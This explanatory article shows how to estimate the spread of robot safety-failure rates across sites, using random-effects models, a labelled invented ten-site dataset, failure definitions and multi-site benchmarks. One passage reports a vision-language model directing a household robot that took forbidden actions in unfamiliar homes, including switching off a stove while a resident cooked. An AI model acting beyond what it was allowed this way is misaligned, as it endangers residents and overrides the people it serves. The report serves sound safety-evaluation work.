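# Measuring how robot safety varies between deployment sites

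## Why one failure rate for all sites is not enough

A multi-site safety evaluation runs the same robot, under the same control program, in several places, such as homes, offices, laboratories or factories, and counts how often something harmful happens in each. The simplest way to report the results is a pooled rate, which is the total number of failures across all sites divided by the total number of attempts. Most people who look at a pooled rate want to know how often the robot will fail in the building where they plan to use it, and the pooled rate is a poor estimate of that.

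A robot's policy is the learned program that turns its camera images, sensor readings and instructions into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as a probability distribution, π(a | o, l), over possible actions a, given what the robot has observed so far, o, and an instruction in words, l. Engineers train most such policies by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces their movements from the accompanying images, but nobody has specified what it should do when the images look different from those in training.

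Evaluators test a policy in episodes, each of which is one attempt by the robot at one task, from reset to stop. For example, someone puts a mug back on the table, starts the robot, and ends the attempt when the robot finishes, runs out of time or looks likely to break something. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for automating such tests, treats evaluation as estimating the robot's probability of success. The robot attempts the same task repeatedly from slightly varied starting positions, and the share of successful attempts is the estimate.

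A safety failure is an event in an episode that harms, or could harm, people, property or the robot, whether or not the robot completes the task. For example, a robot can put a mug on a shelf but knock a glass off the counter on the way. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks robot arms against explicit safety properties, found violations in 29–42% of episodes on one suite of tasks, depending on the policy, including some episodes in which the robot completed the task. Robotics laboratories usually measure task success, so much of the evidence on how policies respond to new surroundings concerns success rather than safety. It is good evidence that behaviour changes from place to place, but weaker evidence of how often the changed behaviour does harm.

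### The same policy in two buildings

The same policy can perform differently from one site to another, even though the program is identical. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboColosseum*, from tests at 124 sites, that the outcome depends jointly on the policy, the robot's setup, the starting conditions and the surroundings. The task can be nominally the same in two kitchens while the object positions, camera angles and lighting differ.

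Some of these differences affect a robot's success rate far more than others. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a simulated test that alters a scene along separate dimensions, such as lighting or camera position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested one policy on it without retraining. New lighting lowered the policy's success rate by 1.6 percentage points and new backgrounds by 1.1. Rearranging the objects lowered it by 21.3 points, and moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. Some of the camera moves were large (up to twice the original distance), so this is close to a worst case. But *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites falls from over 90% to below 30% under camera changes, so the weakness is not limited to one policy. A technician who mounts the camera on a different shelf in each home makes a milder version of the same change.

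Ordinary furniture can have a similar effect. Mirrored wardrobes, for example, are common in bedrooms but presumably rare in robotics laboratories. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a mirror in the workspace of a real robot arm without changing the policy, instructions or cameras. One policy succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts without the mirror, 21 with an upright mirror and 11 with a mirrored tabletop. They also tested five policies in simulation, where the robot touched a single upright mirror in 12.5% to 55% of episodes, depending on the policy.

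Robots of the same model can also differ in hardware and calibration, which is why *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested its policies on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. Here, a site therefore means one physical place and its layout, lighting, objects, people and robot installation.

ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example closest to a safety failure. In their simulation, *HomeLoop*, a vision-language model directs a household robot and the home's networked devices. They ran the model Gemma 4 31B in one house and then in ten others. Over 174 combinations of home and task in the other homes, its success rate was 42.0%, against 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the original house. It also took forbidden actions in 15 of those 174 episodes, but in none of the 40 episodes of the main test. At the rate found in the other homes, 40 episodes would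 have produced only three or four such actions, so finding none is not very surprising. The individual cases are stronger evidence. In the original house the model left the stove alone while a resident was cooking, but it switched the stove off in seven of the eight other homes where the task applied.

### Two levels of variation

Suppose a robot could run at one site for ever with nothing about the site or the robot changing. The share of episodes with a safety failure would settle at some value. Call it the site's true failure rate, pᵢ for site i. Nobody observes pᵢ. Evaluators observe yᵢ failures in nᵢ episodes and compute the observed rate, yᵢ/nᵢ, which lands above or below pᵢ by luck. This is within-site noise, and its variance is

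pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ.

With a true rate of 6%, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points after 200 episodes and 0.5 points after 2,000. (The formula assumes independent episodes. If a camera works loose halfway through the week, failures bunch together and the real noise is larger.)

The true rates p₁, p₂, p₃, … need not be equal, and more testing at one site does not make another site more like it. Heterogeneity means real differences between these rates, beyond what chance would produce in a finite number of episodes. The between-site variance, τ², measures how large these differences are. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two layers to study about 100 job-training centres in the United States, with one layer describing how the centres differ and the other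 describing how individual outcomes arise within a centre.

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots. Two robots, in laboratories in two countries, opened doors and drawers in randomly assembled shelf units. The variance of a robot's score on one random layout comes partly from the layout's difficulty and partly from luck in the attempts, and repeating the attempts reduces only the part due to luck. Difficulty varied considerably between layouts. The Spot robot opened 65% of drawers in one random subset of layouts and 100% in another. Spot was better at opening drawers overall, yet it scored lower on its worst subset than the other robot did on its best. Whole buildings vary in many more ways than shelf layouts, so their difficulty could well differ more.

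One more piece of notation is necessary, because percentages near zero behave awkwardly. If the average failure rate is 6% and the standard deviation across sites is 4 points, then two standard deviations below the average is −2%, which is impossible. Statisticians avoid this by working with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rate of 6% means 6 failures for every 94 safe episodes, and its log-odds are ln(0.06/0.94) = −2.75. A rate of 2% becomes −3.89 and a rate of 15% becomes −1.73. On this scale 2% and 15% lie about equally far from 6%, and every value, however low, converts back to a rate between 0 and 100%. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a systematic review of research on breathlessness, used the same scale because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8. The two-level model then says

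ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ has mean 0 and variance τ².

Here μ is the average log-odds over sites and uᵢ is how far site i differs from that average. Analysts usually assume that the uᵢ follow a normal distribution. A model that treats each site's true rate as a draw from a distribution is called a random-effects model.

Hospital data give a sense of how large τ² can be. Lingsma, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2011), in *Between-centre differences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials*, fitted this model to deaths among 9,978 head-injury patients at 237 hospitals and found τ² = 0.447. This means that the odds of dying ranged from about 0.27 to 3.71 times the average across the middle 95% of hospitals. If the average hospital lost 19.5% of its patients, the trial's overall figure, death rates across those hospitals ranged from roughly 6% to 47%. But a wide range of observed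 rates doesn't prove that sites differ, because chance can also produce one. In *The volume-outcome relationship among severely injured patients*, a study of English trauma centres, observed death rates ranged from 4.7% to 15.0%, yet the estimated τ² was 0.015, about a thirtieth of the head-injury figure, so nearly all of the apparent difference was noise. Evaluators therefore have to work out how much of the observed range chance would have produced anyway.

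### Ten invented sites

The following data set is fictional but plausible enough to work with, and later sections apply each method to it. One policy runs 200 episodes at each of ten sites.

| Site | Episodes | Safety failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Lab 2 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |
| Lab 3 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Office 1 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% |
| Office 2 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% |
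| Office 3 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| Home 1 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Home 2 | 200 | 30 | 15.0% |
| Home 3 | 200 | 18 | 9.0% |
| Home 4 | 200 | 20 | 10.0% |
| All sites | 2,000 | 120 | 6.0% |

The pooled rate is 120/2,000, or 6.0%. The standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion is 0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000), or about 5.0% to 7.0%. This looks precise, and a manufacturer could print it on a data sheet.

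Eight of the ten sites lie outside the 5.0–7.0% interval, Office 2 is on its lower edge, and only Home 1 is well inside. But the interval describes an average over 2,000 episodes, and each site has only 200. Even if every site had a true rate of exactly 6%, four or five of the ten would fall outside it by chance. A fairer comparison uses the range that would contain a single site's observed rate 95% of the time if its true rate were 6%, which is roughly 2.7% to 9.3%. Chance would put about one site in twenty outside that range, but four of the ten are outside it, with Lab 1 and Lab 3 below and Home 2 and Home 4 above. The observed rates also have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with about 1.7 from within-site noise alone, so the sites' true rates do differ.

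The interval is misleading because its formula treats the 2,000 episodes as independent draws with one common failure rate. *Use of hierarchical models to evaluate performance of cardiac surgery centres* criticises standard models in hospital statistics for a similar assumption, that patients are independent even though they are grouped in hospitals. In the Italian data it examines, the overall death rate after heart-bypass surgery was 2.61%, but the rates at individual centres ranged from 0.33% to 7.63%. In the robot example, ten sites with exactly 12 failures each would produce the same 6.0% and the same interval as the table above, so anyone who saw only the pooled figures could not tell the two situations apart.

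### Average, spread and the next site

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) make this complaint about medical research in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. They compared eight real trials whose results agreed closely with an artificial set of 80 studies whose results varied widely. The usual analysis gave both sets the same average effect and the same standard error. Higgins and colleagues argue that an analyst should report the average, the heterogeneity and a prediction for a new study, and that the prediction is potentially the most relevant. A pooled failure rate does not separate these three.

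The 6.0% average depends on how much testing happened at each site. Labs are convenient, so the evaluators might well have run 600 episodes in each lab instead of 200. With the same lab failure rates, the pooled rate would then have been 150/3,200, or 4.7%, with no change in the robot or the buildings. The stated precision is also wrong. If sites are the units that vary, the standard error of the average is 4.1/√10, or about 1.3 percentage points, rather than the 0.5 given by the textbook formula. A company could reasonably use the pooled rate if it will run its robots in this same mix of buildings and cares only about its total number of incidents, but the family in Home 2 cares about the failure rate in their own home.

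The spread in failure rates between sites informs different decisions than a single overall rate does. If the failure rate were 6% everywhere, the operator would need a better policy. If it is 2.5% in labs and 10% in homes, as in the table, the operator might restrict where the robot works or find out why it fails more often in homes.

Someone about to install the robot in an eleventh building wants the failure rate for that building. It could plausibly be 2% or 15%, and an interval of 5.0% to 7.0% excludes both. The appropriate tool is a prediction interval, which gives a range for the true rate at one new site. If true rates differ between sites, this interval stays wide no matter how many episodes the evaluators run at the old ones.

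None of these problems is specific to robots. Medical researchers met them in trials run at many hospitals and in meta-analysis, which combines separate studies of one question. Education researchers met them when comparing schools, and psychologists when repeating one experiment in many laboratories. Their methods also work for robots, and for driverless cars operating in several cities, with one adjustment. Trial researchers mostly study whether a treatment's effect varies, whereas a robot's failure rate is an outcome, like a death rate. Edgar, Roberts and Sharples (2021) call this distinction key in *Including random centre effects in design, analysis and presentation of multi-centre trials*. In the head-injury trial, the odds of dying differed more than tenfold between the ends of the range that Lingsma and colleagues estimated for hospitals, while the odds ratio for the treatment ran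 only from 1.17 to 1.26. Comparing two groups within each hospital cancels most of the differences between hospitals. Robot benchmarks that run two policies side by side in the same room have the same advantage, which makes them good at ranking policies, but a safety evaluator needs to measure the differences that this comparison cancels.

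## Defining the failure, choosing the sites and running one protocol

To compare failure rates between sites, evaluators have to count the same event in the same way at each one. Task success, the usual measure in robotics laboratories, is a poor guide to safety.

### Why task success cannot stand in for safety

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two widely used simulated benchmarks, one with a robot arm at a table and one with a mobile robot in a kitchen, without changing the tasks. The checks cover eight kinds of event, including pressing too hard on furniture, pushing aside an object unrelated to the task, and letting a held object slip. Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet each broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of episodes. In the kitchen, robots broke a rule in 38–56% of successful episodes. Two kitchen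 policies completed 81.9% and 43.1% of their tasks but had almost equal shares of safe episodes, at 50.1% and 52.0% respectively.

Robots that move around a house can also complete a trip successfully but hit things on the way. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published programs that follow written directions through simulated homes, and recorded a contact whenever an obstacle cut short a forward step. Depending on the program, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful trips included at least one contact, and the program with the best success rate also had the highest share. The simulator records neither force nor damage, so these figures don't show how often contact would cause harm.

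A low failure rate can mislead too, because a robot that cannot do the task has few chances to do harm. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated household scenes in which following the instruction causes harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door, and 12 similar scenes with nothing at risk. The policy OpenVLA caused harm in only 1.1% of the hazardous episodes, but it completed none of the harmless tasks. After further training on harmless demonstrations, it completed more of the harmless tasks, and its harm rate rose to 11.0%. The harm rate of another policy, π0.5, rose from 19.0% to 34.6% after the same kind of training.

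A building could look safe because the robot rarely completes its task there. If the robot in Office 1 usually fails to open the cupboard, it will rarely drop anything from it, and the office will look safe until someone fixes the problem. Evaluators should therefore report task completion beside the safety failure rate for every site. They should also count safety failures over all episodes, since Fan and colleagues found broken rules in 58% of unsuccessful episodes and 22% of successful ones.

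### Deciding what counts as a failure

Safety failures include events that could have caused harm, even if they didn't, so evaluators have to use a lot of judgment in deciding what counts. For example, they must decide how hard a robot arm can press on a table before it counts as a failure. Fan and colleagues set the limit at 200 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 20 kilograms, based on a technical specification for robots that work beside people. They then rescored the same episodes with other force limits, keeping every other rule the same.

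| Limit on contact force | Unsafe tabletop episodes | Unsafe kitchen episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 newtons | 39.1% | 73.7% |
| 200 newtons | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| 500 newtons | 13.0% | 23.2% |

The robots are the same in every row. If one site applied the 100-newton limit and another the 500-newton limit, a tabletop robot that behaved identically at both would look three times as dangerous at the first. On the log-odds scale the gap is 1.46, more than twice the τ of 0.67 that Lingsma and colleagues estimated for death rates across hospitals. This false heterogeneity comes from how people count failures rather than from what the robot does. Running more episodes doesn't remove it and only makes the false difference look more certain.

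Details that few people would consider part of the definition can have the same effect. Most of the tabletop force violations lasted a single control step (a twentieth of a second), and 64% of the violations disappeared when Fan and colleagues required two steps in a row. A site whose force sensor takes ten readings a second would miss many of the knocks recorded by a site that takes twenty. The detection method also matters. Pham and colleagues compared two detectors on the same trips by one program. The simulator's collision flag found contact in 41.7% of the successful trips. A common substitute, which registers contact only when the robot stops moving, found it in 6.4%, because it misses robots that keep moving as they slide along a wall.

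Yes-or-no counting also treats a press of 201 newtons and a blow of 500 newtons the same. Fan's team therefore scores how far the worst violation in each episode goes past its limit, from 0 at the limit to 1 at a "severe" mark. For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe mark is 400, so a press of 300 newtons scores (300 − 200)/(400 − 200), or 0.5. Policies can rank differently on frequency and severity. Of the nine kitchen policies, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of episodes, but the highest average severity.

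*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 438 videos of household robot accidents, instead uses four severity grades based on the likely injury or cost. Grades probably suit a study of real homes better, since someone watching a video can tell a scratched table from a cut hand but can't measure force in newtons. The evaluators decide in advance the lowest grade that counts as a failure. A high threshold limits the count to events that people care about but leaves very few of them, while a low one includes plenty of events, many of them trivial. If the scorers grade every event, the evaluators can report both counts.

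A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as episodes or hours. Suppose an episode lasts one minute in a lab and three minutes in a home, where there is more clutter to work around. The three labs in the invented data then had 15 failures in 10 hours, or 1.5 an hour, and the four homes had 80 failures in 40 hours, or 2.0 an hour. The homes' failure rate is four times the labs' per episode but only a third higher per hour. A family that asks for a few chores a day will care about failures per episode, and a company that runs its robots around the clock may care more about failures per hour. The evaluators should log both episodes and hours, and choose one rate for the main analysis before they see the results.

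One episode can also contain several failures. Pham and colleagues distinguish collision steps from collision events, where an event is an unbroken run of steps in contact. The two counts can move in opposite directions. When they added software that turned one navigation program away from obstacles, its collision steps fell from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but its collision events rose from 3.4 to 6.3, because long pushes became several short touches. The simplest rule is to record whether each episode contained any failure. This treats one collision the same as five, but it gives the count that the formulas for yᵢ failures in nᵢ episodes require.

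### Operator stops

A real robot usually has an operator standing by with a stop button, and operators differ in how soon they press it. Suppose a nervous operator in Home 1 stops the robot ten times when nothing was about to go wrong. If every stop counts as a failure, Home 1 goes from 12 failures to 22 and its rate rises from 6% to 11%, above Home 4's 10%. Counting stops as safe can produce the opposite error. If the operator in Home 4 steps in just before ten of what would have been 20 failures, Home 4's rate falls from 10% to 5%. Excluding the stopped episodes doesn't help much, because in Home 4 those are the dangerous ones.

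Pu and colleagues mark several moments in each accident video, including when the robot first visibly heads for danger and the point of no return. Scorers could use the first of these to sort operator stops. If the arm was already heading for the glass when the operator stopped it, the stop counts as a failure; otherwise the episode is an incomplete attempt. People will still disagree about some stops, so it is worth calculating each site's failure rate twice, counting all of these as failures and then none. If the ranking of the sites depends on that choice, it reflects the operators more than the sites.

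### Who judges the episodes

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third a success. The team recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria in advance and that somebody else do the scoring, because a second reader finds the ambiguities. They also recommend that the people who demonstrate tasks to the robot not score it, since they know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well.

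If ten sites each use their own judge, disagreements like the one about the cup will look like differences in safety between sites. A strict judge in Home 2 and a lenient one in Lab 1 would be enough to widen the measured gap between them. The best protection against this is for every site to send its video to one central team, which scores the episodes in random order, with two people scoring each one. The scorers can't be fully blind, since they can see whose kitchen it is, but the organisers can hide the policy version, the site's running total and the local operator's opinion. *HomeSafe-Bench* shows why the second scorer is necessary. Its two annotators' labels or timings differed by more than the permitted amount on 238 of the 438 videos, which then had to be annotated again.

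Central scoring cannot recover what the cameras and sensors missed. Fan and colleagues tried their rules on a cheap real arm that had no force sensor, so they had to drop the force rules. They scored only two of the eight kinds of event, both from video: bystander objects that moved, and held objects that slipped or fell. For the first, they counted any visible movement, because a 5-millimetre shift isn't visible on video. Of 26 successful attempts, 4 were unsafe, and in all 4 the object slipped or fell early but still landed in the box. One team member labelled each attempt once, so this is little more than a pilot. If some sites have force sensors and others don't, a fair comparison can use only the checks that every site can make. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 episodes, but it used exact object positions from a simulator, which are not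 available in a home.

### What counts as one site

A site may need to be defined by its layout as well as its location. Kress-Gazit and colleagues trained a policy to fold a T-shirt with a two-armed robot and tested it from a fixed set of starting arrangements. On four of these arrangements, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts before the laboratory was reorganised and in 0 of 8 afterwards. If the reorganisation had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 500 times. The team suspects that the robot's surroundings had come to differ from those in its training data, but did not isolate the cause.

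Conditions can change for a robot even when its address and policy stay the same, so a site could mean a room, a building, or one installation of the robot on one date. Rooms are too small a unit. The kitchen and living room of one house share a robot, an installer and a household, so their failure rates will tend to be similar. Testing five rooms in each of two houses therefore covers two sites thoroughly, and an analysis that treats the rooms as ten sites will be far too confident about the failure rate at a new one. The building is usually the right unit, because people decide building by building whether to install a robot.

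Dates still matter, and a small extension of the two-level model shows why. Write the log-odds of failure at site i on visit t as

μ + uᵢ + vᵢₜ,

where uᵢ is the lasting difference between this site and the average, with variance τ², and vᵢₜ is whatever was particular to that visit, with variance ω². If the evaluators visit each site once, the spread they see between sites reflects τ² + ω², and no later analysis can separate the two. For someone who wants to know how the robot will do in a new building in its first week, the sum is the right quantity. For a family that will keep the robot for years, it matters a good deal which part is larger. Suppose Home 2's 30 failures came as 5 in the first hundred episodes and 25 in the second hundred, after the family had moved a lamp. The 15% in the table would then describe neither week.

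A workable rule is to treat each building as a site, record every installation and visit separately, and start a new visit whenever someone remounts a camera, recalibrates the robot or rearranges the room. At least some sites need a second visit a few weeks later. Repeating a small fixed set of starting arrangements at the beginning and end of each visit helps detect drift. Task success is the better signal because it is much more common than harm. A fall in task success from 13 in 20 to 0 in 8 is obvious, whereas a doubling of the harm rate from 6% to 12% would add only about one harmful episode in 20.

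### Convenience, stratified and random samples

The easiest sites to test are the ones that already have a robot, or whose owners are friends of the team. A convenience sample of such sites can show that failure rates differ among them, but not how much rates differ among sites in general. It will often understate the spread, because places that are easy to reach tend to be alike. An evaluator who tested only the three invented labs would have seen rates of 2.0%, 2.5% and 3.0%. The standard deviation of those rates is 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the 1.1 or so that chance alone would give. The evaluator would naturally conclude that the site makes no difference, and would miss the higher failure rates in places like cluttered kitchens.

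Stratified sampling means dividing the possible sites into types and testing several of each. The invented data have three labs, three offices and four homes, with failure rates of 2.5%, 4.2% and 10.0%. A manufacturer that expects 5% of its robots to go to labs, 15% to offices and 80% to homes can weight the three rates accordingly:

0.05 × 2.5% + 0.15 × 4.2% + 0.80 × 10.0% = 8.8%.

This is nearly 50% higher than the pooled 6.0%, from the same 2,000 episodes. The evaluators can now estimate the failure rate for a stated mix of buildings and compare the building types. But stratifying doesn't make the sites in each stratum typical of their type. If all four homes belong to the company's engineers, the 10.0% is a failure rate for engineers' homes and may not hold for others.

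Only random selection deals with that problem. The evaluators start from a list, such as everyone who has ordered the robot, and draw sites from it at random, so that every site has a known chance of selection. They can then make claims about the whole list, including how widely failure rates vary across it. Some people will refuse, though, and if tidy households agree more often than untidy ones, some of the bias returns. A small random sample can also miss a type of building. If one home in ten has an open fire, ten homes drawn at random will include none with a fire about 35% of the time.

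Drawing at random within each stratum combines the advantages of both. The United States injury-surveillance system, which supplied Pu and colleagues with hospital reports of household accidents, uses a stratified sample of about 100 hospitals. A robotics team with a budget for ten sites will probably have a weaker sample, perhaps a few volunteer sites of each type. That is still much better than ten laboratories, provided that the team describes how it found the sites and doesn't present the results as if the sites had been chosen at random.

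### One protocol at every site

Medical researchers who run a trial in many hospitals write one protocol before the first patient enrols, and every hospital follows it. Psychologists borrowed the idea to test whether well-known experiments give the same result everywhere. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), known as Many Labs 1, reports repeat tests of 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 27 in laboratories and 9 online. Participants did the experiments in a web browser, through one central system that also stored the data. Each team had to follow the protocol as written, test at least 80 people, post a video of its set-up and document any changes. The organisers specified the main analysis before anyone collected data, and listed where they later had to depart from it.

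Robot evaluators can copy nearly all of this. Instead of a shared web page, they need a frozen policy, with the same software version, camera model and mounting instructions at every site. If the company updates the policy every month and tests the labs in January and the homes in June, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the buildings or the software versions. The protocol also has to fix the wording of the instructions, how people reset the scene, the time limit, and when an operator may press stop.

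Registering the analysis means publishing, before testing starts, the outcome, the threshold, the exposure unit, the statistical model and the reasons for excluding an episode. Exclusions are the most tempting way to bias the result, and people often do it without meaning to. Home 2 had 30 failures in 200 episodes, or 15%. Someone who is sure the robot is better than that may remember that the light was odd one afternoon and drop 40 episodes, 14 of them failures. That leaves 16 failures in 160 episodes, or 10%, which makes Home 2 look like an ordinary home. A written rule that allows exclusions for a power cut but not for bad light would keep those 40 episodes in the analysis and the failure rate at 15%.

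### What the Many Labs projects found

The site mattered very little in Many Labs 1. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, and success depended almost entirely on which effect was being tested. Sites differed by more than chance mostly on the largest effects. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) then tried to replicate 28 findings, using protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance. *Kinds of Replication*, an article on what psychologists mean by repeating an experiment, reports that this second project covered 125 samples and 15,305 participants in 36 countries. Only 15 of the 28 findings replicated, and again the laboratory or sample made little difference.

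Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, reanalysed 68 effects tested in 13 multi-laboratory projects, including these two. They found no statistically significant heterogeneity for 48 effects (71%). However, the projects had on average only a 43% chance of detecting small heterogeneity, meaning about a quarter of the observed variation. They had good power to detect anything larger. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence against large differences between sites, but weak evidence against small ones.

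They also found that larger effects varied more, possibly because some laboratories measured them less accurately than others. If the true correlation between two traits is 0.5 everywhere, but imperfect questionnaires shrink it to 60% of its size in one laboratory and 80% in another, the laboratories will observe 0.30 and 0.40. If the true correlation is zero, both will observe zero. Robot failure counts can differ between sites for the same reason. If a robot fails in 10% of episodes at each of two sites, but the judges notice 60% of the failures at one and 90% at the other, the recorded rates will be 6% and 9%.

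Even in psychology, some researchers dispute that sites hardly matter. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, argue that the heterogeneity in Many Labs 2 has consequences for failed replications and statistical power. Others object to the sample of sites, which is the problem of the three labs on a much larger scale. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* points out that the sites were volunteers and the selection of effects was idiosyncratic. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a re-analysis of the Many Labs 2 data, found little cultural variety among the sites and low power to detect cultural differences. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, similarly concede that their own low estimates come from multi-laboratory studies carried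 out mostly in rich Western countries.

### Would robots vary as little?

These results are a weak reason to expect little variation between robot sites, mainly because robot sites differ in ways that the labs in these studies did not. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues list four things that can change between studies: the people, the setting, the treatment and the measurements. The Many Labs projects changed only the people and the setting. A student in Prague and a student in Florida looked at the same questions on a screen, and the room around them mattered little. A robot's policy acts on camera images of the room, so a new kitchen changes the policy's input, which makes it more like a new treatment than a new setting. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on rating scales, notes that heterogeneity in direct replications is likely to be near the low end of the possible range, and that varying the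 strength of the treatment would usually add more.

Most of the Many Labs effects are also comparisons between two groups in the same laboratory, so, like the treatment effects in hospital trials, they should vary less than a failure rate does. Nearly half of the findings in Many Labs 2 did not replicate, and these null results lower the average heterogeneity because an effect that is zero everywhere can't vary much from place to place. The robot policies described earlier lost from 1 to 79 percentage points of task success when researchers altered the scene or the camera, which suggests that the surroundings do matter.

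Many Labs 1 found that, for the effects it studied, results depended little on culture or on whether people took part online, although many researchers had assumed that both mattered a lot. An evaluator who sees a failure rate of 3% in one building and 6% in another may make a similar mistake and blame the lighting without evidence. The methods of these projects work well for robots, but their estimates of how much sites differ don't apply to robots.

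### What to standardise and what to leave alone

McShane, Tackett and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, complain that the designers of such projects have either made heterogeneity impossible to assess or tried to eliminate it. A robotics team could easily do the same by sending every site an identical table, lamp and set of mugs. The failure rates would probably move closer together, but the team would have measured only how the robot performs with that setup, not how it performs in customers' homes.

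Letting each site decide everything is no better, because the results depend on the task. In the kitchen benchmark, every policy Fan and colleagues tested broke a safety rule in every successful episode of one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter. On another task, at least one policy had no violations in its successful episodes. A home that chose the drawer task would look dangerous because of the task. So all sites should run the same list of tasks in the same proportions, and they should certainly share the policy, the definition of failure, the stop rule and the scorers. The evaluators should leave the layout, the lighting, the household's own objects and the people who live there as they are, because these are what they came to study.

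Some tasks fall in between, because the same words can mean different things in different buildings. Many Labs 1 had the same problem, so Klein and colleagues converted feet and miles into metric units for some countries and changed the names of countries in the questions to keep the meaning the same. "Put the cup away" might mean a low shelf in one home and a cupboard above the stove in another. The evaluators have to decide before they start what they want to measure. If they want to know how the robot copes with real requests, that difference belongs in the results. If they want to compare kitchens on equal terms, they need to specify a shelf of about the same height.

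A reasonable compromise is to run, say, 40 extra episodes at each site with a standard kit of objects in fixed positions. These episodes can also serve as the check for drift between visits. If task success with the kit differs between sites, the likely causes are the installation, the camera or the light. If it is similar everywhere but failure rates with the household's own things differ, the objects and the layout are more likely causes. Forty episodes per site allow only a coarse comparison. With a success rate around 65%, two sites would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The main failure rate should still come from the ordinary episodes, with the household's own cups on its own shelves.

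## What evaluations of robots at several sites have found

Several research groups have run the same robot policies at more than one site, with the largest project covering 124. Most wanted to find the best policy, and few asked how much one policy's failure rate varies between sites. They therefore recorded which of two policies did better far more carefully than how often either one failed.

### From scores to rankings

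Researchers have compared ranks instead of scores since at least *RB2* (2022), a benchmark first presented at a conference in 2021. Two laboratories with the same make of robot arm tested five learning methods on four tasks: pouring, scooping, insertion and zipping. Each laboratory ranked the methods on its own results, and the project combined the data into one global ranking. Comparing ranks is attractive because the order of the methods might not depend on a laboratory's cameras, table and objects, as its scores do.

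One method came first or joint first on every task in both laboratories, and another always came last. The other methods' ranks varied more. On the zipping task, one laboratory ranked all five methods from first to fifth, while the other ranked four of them joint first. The global ranking placed one of those four methods fourth, although the first laboratory had ranked it second.

Ranks like these don't measure how much failure rates differ between laboratories. A method could come first in both laboratories and fail in 5% of attempts at one and 40% at the other. The two laboratories also weren't testing identical policies. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that teams had to retrain every method at each new institution. A gap between laboratories could therefore come from the training as easily as from the site.

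Atreya's team avoided this problem by using policies that work in new places without retraining. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm, mounted on a movable desk. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and hides their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, chooses a task, and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better, and explains why.

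The universities made 612 such comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, Atreya and colleagues compared it with a reference ranking from running all seven policies on all 612 tasks, a total of 4,284 episodes. For the same number of episodes, the paired comparisons came closer to the reference than the conventional method of testing on a fixed set of tasks in one place. This is good evidence that spreading tests over several places improves a ranking.

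RoboArena's results are not evidence of how much the places differ, because the evaluators chose their own tasks. One university might have asked the robot to close a drawer and another to squeeze ketchup, and their success rates would differ even if the rooms were identical. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that runs on a group of cheap robot arms, says that RoboArena relies on preferences between policies because absolute success rates are not comparable. The evaluators also had no separate field for recording safety failures. If one policy finishes the task but knocks over a glass, and the other stops halfway without touching anything, the winner depends on what that evaluator cares about.

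RoboArena has kept growing. It lists a February 2026 data release on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a third-party catalogue entry, describes a July release with 3,883 sessions and 10,783 episodes. The labels in the July release are instructions, preferences, scores and written feedback. If the records also identify the institution, researchers could estimate how much task success varies between institutions. To measure safety failures, they would have to rescore the videos.

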